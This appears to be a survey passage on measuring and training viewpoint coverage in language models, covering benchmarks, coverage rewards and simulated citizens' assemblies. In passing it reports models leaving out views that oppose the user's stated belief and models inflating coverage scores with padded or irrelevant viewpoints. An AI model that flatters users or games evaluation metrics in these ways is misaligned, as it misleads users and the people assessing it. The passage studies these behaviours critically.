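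*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference set of opinions from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and everyday moral disputes. Its method, PluralEval, uses a program to split the comments into single claims and group those that express the same opinion. A model judge then checks which of these opinions an answer expresses. PluralEval is much cheaper than OvertonBench because it doesn't need people to rate the answers.

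This measure also relies more on the judge. In a check of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with human raters 80% of the time. In most of its errors, it accepted an opinion that was on the same topic as the one in the reference set but differed slightly from it. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models, because it applies to all of them. But it may favour models that write long answers covering many topics, since these give the judge more chances to find a match.

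One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that nobody had tested whether people see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that such a test is difficult because the raters would have to know every view in the crowd. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty because each participant has to recognise only their own view. Another reviewer pointed out that the method pools coverage over several responses to the same prompt, while a user normally sees only one. A model could therefore score well by giving a different one-sided answer each time.

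Models cover fewer viewpoints when the prompt includes the user's belief. They leave out views that oppose it, which is a form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Including the user's belief also made models worse at judging what other people think. When GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions on a moral dispute, its accuracy was 77.4% without the user's belief in the prompt and 71.2% with it.

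*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent the whole population across its conversations while repeating each user's opinion back to them. A doctor who tells the model that it would be cruel to frighten the parents might get the case for silence, while a patients' advocate might get the case for telling them. Both views would appear across the model's answers, but neither user would see the one they most needed to consider. OvertonBench can't detect this problem because its questions don't include any information about who is asking.

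### Covering the points but not the perspectives

An answer can include every point that people make without combining the points as people do. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) measured both the coverage and the combination of points, using reviews of 100 books from the website Goodreads. They grouped similar sentences into "aspects", such as praise for a character or a complaint about the ending. They then counted how many sentences in each review belonged to each aspect, and sorted each book's reviews into five groups so that reviews with similar counts were together. Each group is a "latent perspective", a typical way of looking at the book that no reviewer has to state outright.

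| Source of reviews | Aspects covered (%) | Perspectives covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain prompt | 41.4 | 35.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, a different character for each review | 65.5 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5, plain prompt | 71.8 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.5, a different character for each review | 97.9 | 33.8 |

Held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. With role prompts, Gemini's reviews touched on almost every aspect that people write about, so a measure that counted only aspects would have rated them almost perfect. But the reviews still fell mostly into one or two of the five groups.

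The researchers chose the number five, and a different number would change the scores. The results also describe sets of 100 reviews rather than single answers, and they concern tastes in novels rather than positions on moral questions. Still, a similar gap could easily arise in an answer about the hospital. The answer might cover every consideration by mentioning honesty, distress and the family's wishes, but weigh them in only one way.

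### The case for measuring validity as well

The main objection to coverage is that a model can raise it by listing more views, including views that nobody holds or can defend. OvertonBench does not penalize this, because participants who find their own view in an answer can give the answer a 5 whatever else it contains.

Wu and Bodhwani, in their October 2026 survey, propose reporting coverage together with validity. If *H* is the set of views that people support and *M* is the set of views in the answer, then

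coverage = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*H*| and validity = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M*|,

where |*M* ∩ *H*| is the number of views that appear in both. Suppose people support five views on the penicillin error. An answer that gives four views, three of them from this set, has a coverage of 3/5 and a validity of 3/4. An answer that gives 12 views, four of them from the set, has a higher coverage, 4/5, but a validity of only 1/3. PluralEval already reports a measure of this kind, under the name precision.

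The remedy is limited because a reasonable view can be missing from the reference set. For comparison, Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, asked for unusual uses of everyday objects and measured how much of the range of human ideas a model covered and what share of the model's ideas fell within that range. In one small example, people suggested using a rope to "lasso cattle", to "lasso cows and steer", to make a swing and as a belt. A model suggested lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Its coverage is 3/4, because lassoing cattle matches two of the four human ideas and the swing matches a third. Of the model's three ideas, 2/3 fall within the human range.

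| Average on the object task (%) | Human ideas covered | Ideas within the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, less random sampling | 20.8 | 97.1 |
| Five models, more random sampling | 49.5 | 91.7 |
| A second group of people | 88.9 | 90.0 |

More random sampling increased coverage and put more ideas outside the human range, which is consistent with the objection. But the second group of people gave ideas outside that range slightly more often than the models did. A low validity score may therefore mean that an answer contains nonsense, or only that the reference sample was too small. To find out which, someone has to read the unmatched views and judge whether they are defensible.

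### Telling viewpoints apart

Validity scores are also easy to inflate with paraphrases. If the four-view answer stated each of its three supported views twice, six of its seven entries would be supported and its validity score would rise from 0.75 to 0.86. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend merging duplicates before scoring, which requires a judge that can recognise the same view in different words.

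In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took 762 opinions on 100 topics from the debate website Kialo and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as five longer arguments in the style of Reddit comments. They then tested 12 models and human participants on three tasks.

| Task | Best model (% correct) | People (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a mixed passage | 36.2 | 44.0 |
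| Match an argument to the opinion it came from | 85.4 | 90.6 |
| Decide which side a mixed passage mostly supports | 76.4 | 85.6 |

In the counting task, the models usually counted different wordings of the same opinion as different opinions. One passage about schools contained eight arguments based on four opinions, and four of the arguments made the same point, that pressure to conform harms pupils' mental health. On the 47 passages that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the models' counts were too high. A judge with this tendency would count more viewpoints in an answer than it contains.

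Many errors in the third task came from passages in which the writer concedes a point before rejecting it, including 20 of the 34 passages that every model misjudged. For example, a writer arguing for legalising cannabis might begin by admitting that it has health risks, and the models would classify the passage as opposing legalisation. This matters for measuring coverage because a good answer often includes an objection followed by a reply.

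People's low score on counting opinions suggests that the task itself is unclear. They were off by 1.01 opinions on average, slightly more than GPT-4o mini at 0.94. A researcher could count "tell the parents if they ask" and "tell the parents if they can use the information" as one view or two, depending on how finely they divide opinions, and a finer division makes full coverage harder to reach.

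### Who supplies the reference set

Every coverage score depends on whose views are counted. OvertonBench used English speakers in the United States, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male. The choice of group can completely change a weighted score, because a majority view in one population, such as wanting to hear about near misses, may be a minority view in another.

Small samples also miss rare views. If 1% of a population holds a view, a random sample of 60 people has a 55% chance of including nobody who holds it, and a model then gets no credit for including that view. Wu and Bodhwani advise asking who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and how the researchers handled disagreement among those judges.

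A single score doesn't identify what is missing either. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises earlier coverage studies for not discussing which topics the models leave out or the consequences. Two answers about the penicillin error could score 0.6, but a hospital would probably be more concerned about one that left out the duty to tell the parents.

### False balance

A reference set can also include too many viewpoints. Sorensen and colleagues limited the Overton window to reasonable answers, but OvertonBench counts every group of participants without checking whether its view is reasonable. Some groups contain only one person. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight groups, but each of those four contained only one of the 59 participants.

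The unweighted score can therefore favour answers that give fringe views the same standing as common ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues dropped political questions on which people in a pilot study nearly all agreed, because these don't bring out meaningful disagreement. This probably also reduced the risk of false balance, but some of the questions they kept still carry it. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of 13 groups and o4-mini covered five, which made o4-mini's score two and a half times as high. But Claude's two groups contained 50 of the 61 participants, and o4-mini's five contained 53.

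Weighting by group size fixes this example, where the scores become 0.82 and 0.87, but it also means that omitting a small minority barely lowers an answer's score. If 3% of parents have a religious reason to refuse a treatment, a doctor may need to know that reason more than the majority's. Popularity isn't enough to decide which small groups deserve space, since a rare view may rest on a false claim or on a serious reason that few people have had to consider. Someone has to judge each case, and reporting both weighted and unweighted scores at least lets readers see where that judgement matters.

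### Longer answers

As with MoReBench's criteria, a model may score higher on coverage by writing more. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effect of length to future work. Until someone measures it, it is hard to interpret a comparison between a short plain answer and the output of a system with several roles. Researchers could set the same word limit for both, or plot coverage against length.

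A word limit would also make the test better reflect what readers need. OvertonBench found 19 groups on the question of firing government workers. An answer that lists a position for each group might get a perfect score but be useless to someone who wants to understand the main disagreement.

### Hedging without real alternatives

Words such as "perhaps" and "it seems" can make an answer look open to several views when it supports only one. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash 24 prompts each about ambiguous social situations, such as a date laughing all evening but leaving without mentioning another meeting. In 63 of the 72 responses, the model hedged its wording but built the answer around one interpretation.

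The researchers also found 63 responses with advice that made sense only under one interpretation. They counted nine responses that kept the uncertainty open, favouring no interpretation and giving no such advice, but their figures for each model suggest there were at most three. Gemini gave such advice in all 24 of its responses and GPT-4o in 23, while Claude hedged around a single interpretation in 22.

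One researcher did all the coding, nobody checked it independently, and the models date from March 2025 or earlier. The criterion for advice is also strict. When a user asked whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini suggested a gentle conversation to "remove the ambiguity". Yuan and colleagues counted this as settling on one reading, but asking the friend is also sensible when nobody knows the answer. The finding about hedged wording is more convincing because it doesn't depend on whether advice is appropriate.

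A measure that checks only whether an answer mentions a view can count a brief dismissal as coverage. An answer about the penicillin error might read, "Some families may prefer not to know, but honesty matters most, so tell them today." A lenient model judge could count the case for silence as covered. People who hold that view would probably rate the answer low, because it mentions their conclusion but none of their reasons.

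## Training models to cover more viewpoints

Role prompts and groups of agents leave the model unchanged, but developers can also train a model so that its ordinary answers cover more viewpoints. Nearly every model that people use has gone through post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant. Post-training usually combines fine-tuning on example answers with a method that makes preferred answers more likely, and it changes how varied the model's answers are.

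### What ordinary post-training does to variety

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argued that post-training gathers the variety once spread across several answers into single, longer answers. They put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and sampled five answers per question from each model. The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model presented both sides far more often, but its five answers resembled one another more and were about 11 times as long as the base model's. When a base answer contained something that the chat answer lacked, that content was usually unhelpful.

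An answer counted as presenting both sides if it gave a yes and a no, so the result is weak evidence about questions with more than two positions. The base model's answers were also too short to leave much room for a second side.

Later studies found large losses of variety across answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published every stage of its training. Averaged over 15 tasks, the version trained to write reasoning traces kept 38% of the base model's variety in meaning, and the version trained to answer directly kept 34%. Versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93%. The reasoning version lost most of its variety during fine-tuning on text from two other models. On a set of prompts about contested topics, it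 lost 78%. Suppressing the reasoning trace did not restore the variety.

These figures don't contradict Lake and colleagues, because 16 answers that all present the same five views would count as having almost no variety. Some of the loss of variety is also welcome. On one set of coding problems, most of it came from removing wrong answers, but questions of value have no answer key to separate wrong answers from unpopular ones.

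A narrow default would matter less if the model could still give other views on request. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models adapt to information in the prompt, such as one person's earlier survey answers. Post-trained models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in seven. The researchers then trained base models on tasks from more than 40 sources, chosen because the tasks have many valid answers or because people answer them differently. On new tasks, the resulting models mostly adapted as well as the base models. The differences in accuracy can be small, though. When Gemma models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the new method scored 42.6%, the base model 42.1% and the ordinary post-trained model 40.4%.

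Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, deliberately produced the same kind of loss by training models towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they chose it even when the prompt told them to answer from the other side. On most of the questions where this happened, they also failed a separate test that asked which answer expressed which value. A little training in identifying the answers raised Llama-3.1's ability to follow instructions to answer from the other side from near zero to over 90%, while its default view largely stayed the same. This doesn't establish that failing to identify the answers causes the failure to follow instructions, because the two kinds of prompt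 were worded alike and part of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

Reinforcement learning can turn a model's slight preference for one view into a near-exclusive one. Training usually penalises a model for moving away from its base version. Let β measure how weak that penalty is. If every answer for one view earns at least Δ more reward than every answer for another, optimal training multiplies the odds of the favoured view over the other by at least exp(βΔ). Suppose a base model is equally likely to argue for telling the parents about the penicillin error and for staying silent, and arguments for telling earn 0.1 more reward. The odds in favour of telling become 2.7 to 1 with β = 10, and 148 to 1 with β = 50.

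### Adding models trained on different communities

One response is to add other models with different leanings. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on text from different communities, defined by outlook or culture. Each small model comments on the user's question, and a larger main model summarises the comments. Anyone can add a model for another community if somebody has collected enough of that community's writing to train it.

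The method worked badly on health questions. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that includes 1,649 situations, each with a list of relevant values. For "Abstain from vaccination", the values are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. A classifier estimates whether a model's answer expresses each value. The table also includes two methods that other researchers later tested on the same situations.

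| Main model (coverage in %) | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for diverse views | Modular Pluralism | Invented characters | Steered activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
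| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

A prompt that asked for diverse views covered more values than Modular Pluralism with every model. The plain prompt also covered more, except with Llama 3 8B, although the paper's text claims it did so with every model. Shetty and colleagues concluded that the community models' comments missed many of the values. On the idea of donating one's only kidney, the summary mostly advised the user to consult a doctor and consider all the factors. Modular Pluralism did better at matching the distribution of a population's answers, where it was sometimes the best method tested.

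Zhong and colleagues proposed the invented characters in the table as a replacement for the community models. They compared their method with a plain prompt but not with the prompt asking for diverse views, which scores higher on four of the seven models.

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's activations instead. A classifier picks the six most relevant of 31 values. The program adds each value's direction to the activations in a separate run, and the main model summarises the six resulting comments. Zheng and colleagues left out the same baseline, but their method beats it on all seven models. The lead is less than four points on five of them, a modest gain for a method that needs six extra runs and access to a model's internals.

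### Rewarding coverage directly

Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one small model to do what Modular Pluralism does with several. They used data from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations with the values, rights and duties that bear on each. More than half of its 31,028 situations had entries that made the same point twice. A similarity model flagged likely duplicates, and a larger language model, Qwen3-14B, judged each pair three times. The researchers removed an entry if Qwen3-14B judged it redundant at least twice. They then dropped situations with fewer than three entries left. For situations with three or four, Qwen3-14B wrote additional entries, which people then reviewed.

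Each of the remaining 30,781 situations had at least five perspectives as the reference set. An OpenAI model wrote the originals and people only checked them, although Fu and colleagues call these "human perspectives".

The small models then learned the format, a list followed by a summary, through fine-tuning on 16,000 answers written by Qwen3-14B. Each line of the list names a perspective and explains it in a sentence, mainly so that a program can score the list.

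To score a list, the program has to decide which lines match which references. A sentence-comparison model gives each pair a similarity score. In an invented example, a model has written three lines about the penicillin error:

| Line in the answer | Reference: duty of honesty | Reference: parents' right to decide | Reference: avoiding needless distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
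| Right to be informed | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Compassion for staff | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The program pairs the line and reference with the highest score in the table, 0.88, and removes both. Otherwise, the first two lines would both match honesty, their most similar reference, and the parents' right to decide would count as missing. The highest remaining score is 0.76, so the second line matches the right to decide. The last pair scores below the threshold of 0.70 and stays unmatched, so coverage is two out of three.

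In tests with paraphrased references, which are easier to match than real answers, this procedure matched every line correctly 94.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the best language model tried. Without the one-to-one rule, the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 39.4% instead of 54.6% on situations with five reference perspectives.

The reward for an answer has three parts:

- Coverage earns up to 1.5, in steps of 0.3. Matching at least 80% of the references earns the full amount.
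- Uniqueness earns up to 0.3, depending on the share of lines that differ from one another.
- Format earns up to 0.2 for following the template and reusing the perspectives' names in the summary, with a deduction for near-duplicate lines.

The three lines above would score 1.2 for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and up to 0.2 for format, for a total of up to 1.7. Because the score rises in steps, an answer that matches eight of ten references scores the same as one that matches all ten. Training therefore does not reward the model for including the last two, which might be the minority views the method is meant to protect.

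For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers have rewards of 1.7, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.8, the results are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step. Every word of an answer gets the same credit, so a pointless line in a good answer also becomes more likely.

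### Results inside and outside the training data

Fu and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 held-out situations from the same collection, using a classifier to estimate how well each answer expressed each reference perspective. They also tested the models on questions from OvertonBench, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict how people would rate the answers. In the table, "prompted" models were instructed to cover several perspectives, while the trained models were asked only for a structured analysis.

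| Model | Held-out situations, prompted (%) | Held-out situations, trained (%) | OvertonBench, prompted | OvertonBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | – | 0.389 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

On the held-out situations, training improved the small models' scores by 72% to 115%, and all three beat GPT-5.4. On OvertonBench, their scores improved by only 8% to 16%, GPT-5.4 outscored all three, and Modular Pluralism beat both Qwen models. Some of the gain therefore carried over to OvertonBench, but most of it seems specific to the kind of list ValuePrism contains. The prompt given to the untrained models probably inflated the gain on the held-out situations, because it asked for historical, technical and economic viewpoints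 while the references consist of values, rights and duties.

The OvertonBench scores are also not comparable with those published by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. The original instruction is to judge whether a whole answer represents a person's view. Fu and colleagues considered this unfair to answers with several perspectives, so they changed the test to whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. This is reasonable to measure, but it favors answers that list many perspectives.

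The trained models' summaries averaged 314 to 349 tokens, compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism and 806 for the prompted Llama model. These counts exclude the lists that the trained models also generate. In one published answer, the list is about as long as the summary, so the reduction in computation is much smaller than the reduction in text for someone who reads only the summary.

Most of the robustness checks support the results. Scores barely changed across three quite different wordings of the request. When the researchers translated the prompts into Chinese, the trained Qwen2.5-3B still scored 59.1% on situations with five references, compared with 36.8% for its prompted version. The trained models also scored well above the prompted ones with two other classifiers. Their lead over Modular Pluralism is less secure, although the paper describes it as consistent. With one of these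 classifiers, on situations with ten references, Modular Pluralism scored 26.0% and the trained models scored 24.0%, 25.8% and 27.1%.

### Matching a target distribution

Coverage treats every view alike, however many people hold it. Multi-Perspective Fusion aims to match a target distribution instead, and it leaves the model's weights alone. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MPF*, wrote prompts for five perspectives: optimistic, realist, empathetic, cautious and critical. The method has two stages:

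1. The model answers a set of questions from each perspective. A program scores how positive or negative the answers are and searches for the mixture of perspectives whose scores come closest to the target.
2. For each new question, the program picks a perspective at random, with the mixture's proportions as probabilities, and the model answers from it. Alternatively, the program draws several answers this way and has a model merge them.

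Guan and colleagues used questions about 30 universities and set two targets for the answers. One target treated every university equally, and the other imitated a recruiter who favours prestigious universities. They measured the mismatch between the answers and each target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On 40 new questions, the divergence fell from 2.07 to 0.09 for the equal target and from 2.42 to 0.18 for the recruiter target. Answers to individual questions still differed from the target by 16% to 18% on average, so the method matches the overall mix much better than individual answers.

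The perspectives are tones of voice, so two cautious answers can support opposite moral positions. For the equal target, the search put nearly all the weight on the cautious perspective for every university, which makes the result hard to distinguish from that of a single role prompt. The recruiter experiment shows that the method can reproduce a prejudice just as easily as it can remove one.

Dierking and colleagues propose training a model's weights towards a target mix of views. A developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training rewards good answers while penalising departures from those frequencies. In theory, the best compromise gives each view a probability proportional to *r*^(1−α) × *q*^α, where *r* is its share under ordinary reward training, *q* is its target share, and α, between 0 and 1, grows with the penalty. For example, if reward training alone would have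 the model argue for telling the parents 95% of the time, and the target is 50%, then with α = 0.5 the model would argue for it 81% of the time. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved the mix of views closer to the target.

The practical version pools answers to all the questions that involve a given value, so a model could meet the target by always defending openness about medical errors and discretion about something else. A parent asking about the penicillin error would then hear only the case for openness.

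### Risks of training for coverage

A model can raise its coverage score without becoming more useful. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, but coverage ended no higher. The uniqueness reward stopped this growth, but it doesn't penalise views that are distinct but irrelevant. No other part of the reward measures validity. Two of the published answers include a right to privacy, one about playing video games when there is no work to do and the other about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed. The model may have learned that lists of viewpoints tend to include this right.

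Training also fixes one reference set in the weights. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may favour the values of majority groups. Users of Modular Pluralism can add a community, and users of Multi-Perspective Fusion can change the target, but a trained model needs retraining when opinions change or someone notices an omission. Training may also make the model worse at expressing views outside the set. Dierking and colleagues found this after training on one side of an issue. Fu and colleagues did not test whether their models can still argue for a single view on request.

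The models may also learn the format without learning to weigh the views. The summary about video games covers ten perspectives, joined by phrases such as "on the other hand". It includes a warning that gaming could interfere with work, although the user has said there is no work to do. It contains no discussion of which perspectives matter most in that situation, and the reward does not favor summaries that do. Other rewards have not clearly done better. When Kim and colleagues rewarded accuracy alone, reconciliation of conflicting views barely increased. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' training on moral arguments made different theories sound more alike.

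All of these training experiments used fairly small models. The largest model that Fu and colleagues trained, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), improved about as much as the smaller ones on the held-out situations, and its OvertonBench score rose from 0.337 to 0.428. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 with prompting alone, and nobody has shown that coverage training would improve a model that strong.

Training models to cover more viewpoints might add little. Lake and colleagues found that a few worked examples and some hints about content could make a base model's answers as similar to the chat model's as the chat model's answers were to one another. If viewpoints work the same way, a strong model may already be able to express most of them, and training would mainly determine which ones it includes without being asked. Researchers could test this by training a frontier model to cover more viewpoints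 and comparing it with the same model without that training, given a good prompt. People who hold the views would rate answers of equal length from both.

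## Groups of models compared with citizens' assemblies

Coverage is measured on a single answer, so it can't show what a discussion achieves, and accuracy tests work only for questions with an answer key. If five agents discuss the hospital's policy and all end up favouring disclosure, they may have weighed the arguments or agreed from the start.

Political scientists face the same problem with citizens' assemblies, in which residents, usually picked at random, spend several days on a policy question and make recommendations. In their research, they score how participants talk to one another and compare participants' survey answers from before and after the discussion.

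### Scoring the conversation

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, introduced the Discourse Quality Index. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of fair discussion, in which people give reasons, consider the common good, respect one another and look for solutions that everyone can accept. Coders take each speech that contains a proposal and mark it in seven categories. The marks for justification run from 0 to 3:

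- 0: "The hospital should tell the parents."
- 1: "The hospital should tell the parents. Think of the child's next hospital." This gives a reason but doesn't connect it to the proposal.
- 2: "Parents who know about the mistake will check the next prescription, so the hospital should tell them."
- 3: The speech contains two complete arguments of this kind.

Two bad arguments can score a 3 for justification on the Discourse Quality Index, the same as two good ones. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list the substance of arguments and the sincerity of speakers among the things the index doesn't measure. Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out on purpose because coders can't observe what a speaker really wants. Language models write courteous, well-justified text by default, so a high score is weak evidence that a group of them has weighed any arguments.

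### Agreeing on what a disagreement is about

The other measure tests for meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how considerations bear on choices. Suppose a nurse and a surgeon disagree about whether to tell families about near misses. The nurse cares most about trust and wants to tell every family, while the surgeon cares most about avoiding distress and wants to stay silent. Their disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about what matters, and each can see how the other reached their view. Two managers who rate every consideration alike but rank the policies in opposite orders lack this understanding, because their stated reasons don't explain their disagreement.

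*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) describes a real group that resembled the two managers. Twelve citizens in Queensland spent four days discussing a road through the Daintree rainforest. At the start, they agreed fairly well on the considerations but not on what to do with the road. The researchers attribute this mismatch to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. By the end, the citizens' agreement on the options had risen to match their agreement on the considerations.

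### Calculating the Deliberative Reason Index

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) puts a number on this match. Each participant rates some 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a shorter list of policies. For each pair of participants, a program calculates how closely their ratings agree and how closely their rankings agree. Both figures are Spearman correlations, which run from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. The index depends on the gap between the two:

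DRI = 1 − (2/*n*ₚ) × Σ |*r*(considerations) − *r*(preferences)|

Here *n*ₚ is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over all of them. The table gives an invented example with three people.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ana and Carla | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The gaps add up to 0.7, so the index is 1 − (2/3) × 0.7 = 0.53. Ben and Carla disagree the most about policy, but they raise the score more than any other pair because they disagree about the considerations to almost the same degree.

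*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) prints this formula and gives its range as −1 to 1, but the lower limit is wrong. Two people with identical ratings and opposite rankings have a gap of 2, which gives a score of −3. Even a group of five can reach −1.5 if its members rate every statement alike and spread their rankings as evenly as possible.

The formula itself looks sound. Niemeyer and colleagues use each pair's distance from the line on which the two correlations are equal. This distance is the gap divided by √2, so it ranks pairs in the same order as the gap does. They also report that random answers score about 0. With 30 statements and five policies, random answers have an average gap of about 0.43, which gives a score of 0.14 under the printed formula. Dropping the factor of 2 would make −1 the true minimum, but random answers would then score 0.57, much further from the reported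 value. The mistake about the range hardly matters in practice, because the lowest score in the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied was −0.07.

Comparing scores across studies, which may use different formulas, is riskier. The software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) can calculate the index with an "original" or an "adjusted" formula and uses the adjusted one by default. Results are also sensitive to the choice of survey statements, as Niemeyer and Veri (2022) acknowledge in *Deliberative Reason Index*.

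The index has two further weaknesses when the participants are language models. Five copies of a model that give identical answers have no gaps and score a perfect 1 without any discussion, so a separate measure of how much the participants differ is needed. A group that shares a false belief and reasons consistently from it can also score well, so someone needs to check the facts.

### What the index does in human groups

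The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums and fell in the other three, and the average rose from 0.30 to 0.45. Forums did best when participants first worked out their own rules for the discussion, which helped particularly on complex issues.

Two control groups answered the survey twice without deliberating. One group's score rose by 0.02 and the other's fell by 0.12, so a change of 0.1 in a single group may be noise.

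### Simulated assemblies

Flechtner reports on 1,980 runs in which five agents twice answered a survey from a real citizens' assembly. The runs cover 12 topics and 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and two mixtures of models from different families. In a third of the runs, the agents didn't talk between the surveys. In another third, they received a short prompt to deliberate, and in the rest they received a longer prompt to give reasons, engage with others' arguments and avoid premature consensus. Each discussion lasted two rounds.

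| Measure | Groups of models | Groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Diversity after discussion | 6.8 | 17.6 |

The models' index and diversity figures come from the longer prompt. The discourse scores cover both prompts and come from AQuA, an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index. The human discourse score comes from Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll whose participants discussed other topics, so the comparison is rough. The models' scores varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 compared with 0.43. In the transcripts, agents acknowledged one another's points and built elaborate policy proposals together, but rarely defended incompatible positions.

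The models gained about 30% as much on the index as people did, but this ratio is very uncertain. When Flechtner resampled the topics, the 95% intervals overlapped: −0.004 to 0.076 for models and 0.026 to 0.196 for people. With the short prompt, the models' gain was smaller and could be due to chance. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, an abstract that covers the same number of runs, calls the gain "small but reliable" but adds that it doesn't survive correction at the level of topics. The gain is probably best treated as unproven on topics outside the set.

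The two gains also measure slightly different things. The models' figure subtracts the change in the runs without discussion, while the human figure seems to be a simple before-and-after difference. Subtracting a control group's change from the human figure might widen the gap. In a study in Uppsala, for example, the two groups that deliberated gained 0.19 and 0.24, while the control group lost 0.12.

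Flechtner argues that discussion between models helps with practical questions and fails on ethically contested ones. The largest gain in the index, about 0.24, was on the future of a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, compared with the 0.13 that Niemeyer and colleagues report for the people who discussed the bridge. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. However, 12 topics are too few to establish this pattern, and the bridge is not clearly a practical question. Some participants saw it as irreplaceable heritage, so the dispute was as much about values as about traffic.

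### Models that start out alike

Flechtner measures diversity as the average distance between two participants' full sets of survey answers. This distance has no natural unit, so the results are best read as ratios. Groups of models started with about a third of the diversity of human groups, and mixing model families raised the average distance only to about 9.5, half the human level. Such mixtures may still be useful for other purposes. The improvements in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, for example, came from groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

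Similar training data and post-training probably explain most of the likeness. In the hospital example, this likeness would mean that five agents with no assigned roles contribute little more than one. They might discuss the parents' rights politely and at length without any of them arguing that the ward should say nothing.

Flechtner also stresses that people's answers moved closer together during deliberation, by about 6%, while the models' moved apart, by about 4%. The models' low starting diversity is a more important finding than this difference. Both changes are small, and models that begin with almost the same answers have little room to converge, so any change they don't all make will push them apart.

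Other studies find strong convergence among agents that start from different positions. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent some of the facts about a moral or news dispute and assigned it an initial answer of yes or no. The agents came to agree more than people do in real online discussions. They also mentioned fewer and fewer of the facts that could change someone's judgement. After three rounds on news disputes, groups of GPT-4.1 agents mentioned 27% to 32% of these facts, and groups of Qwen 3.5 agents mentioned about 71%.

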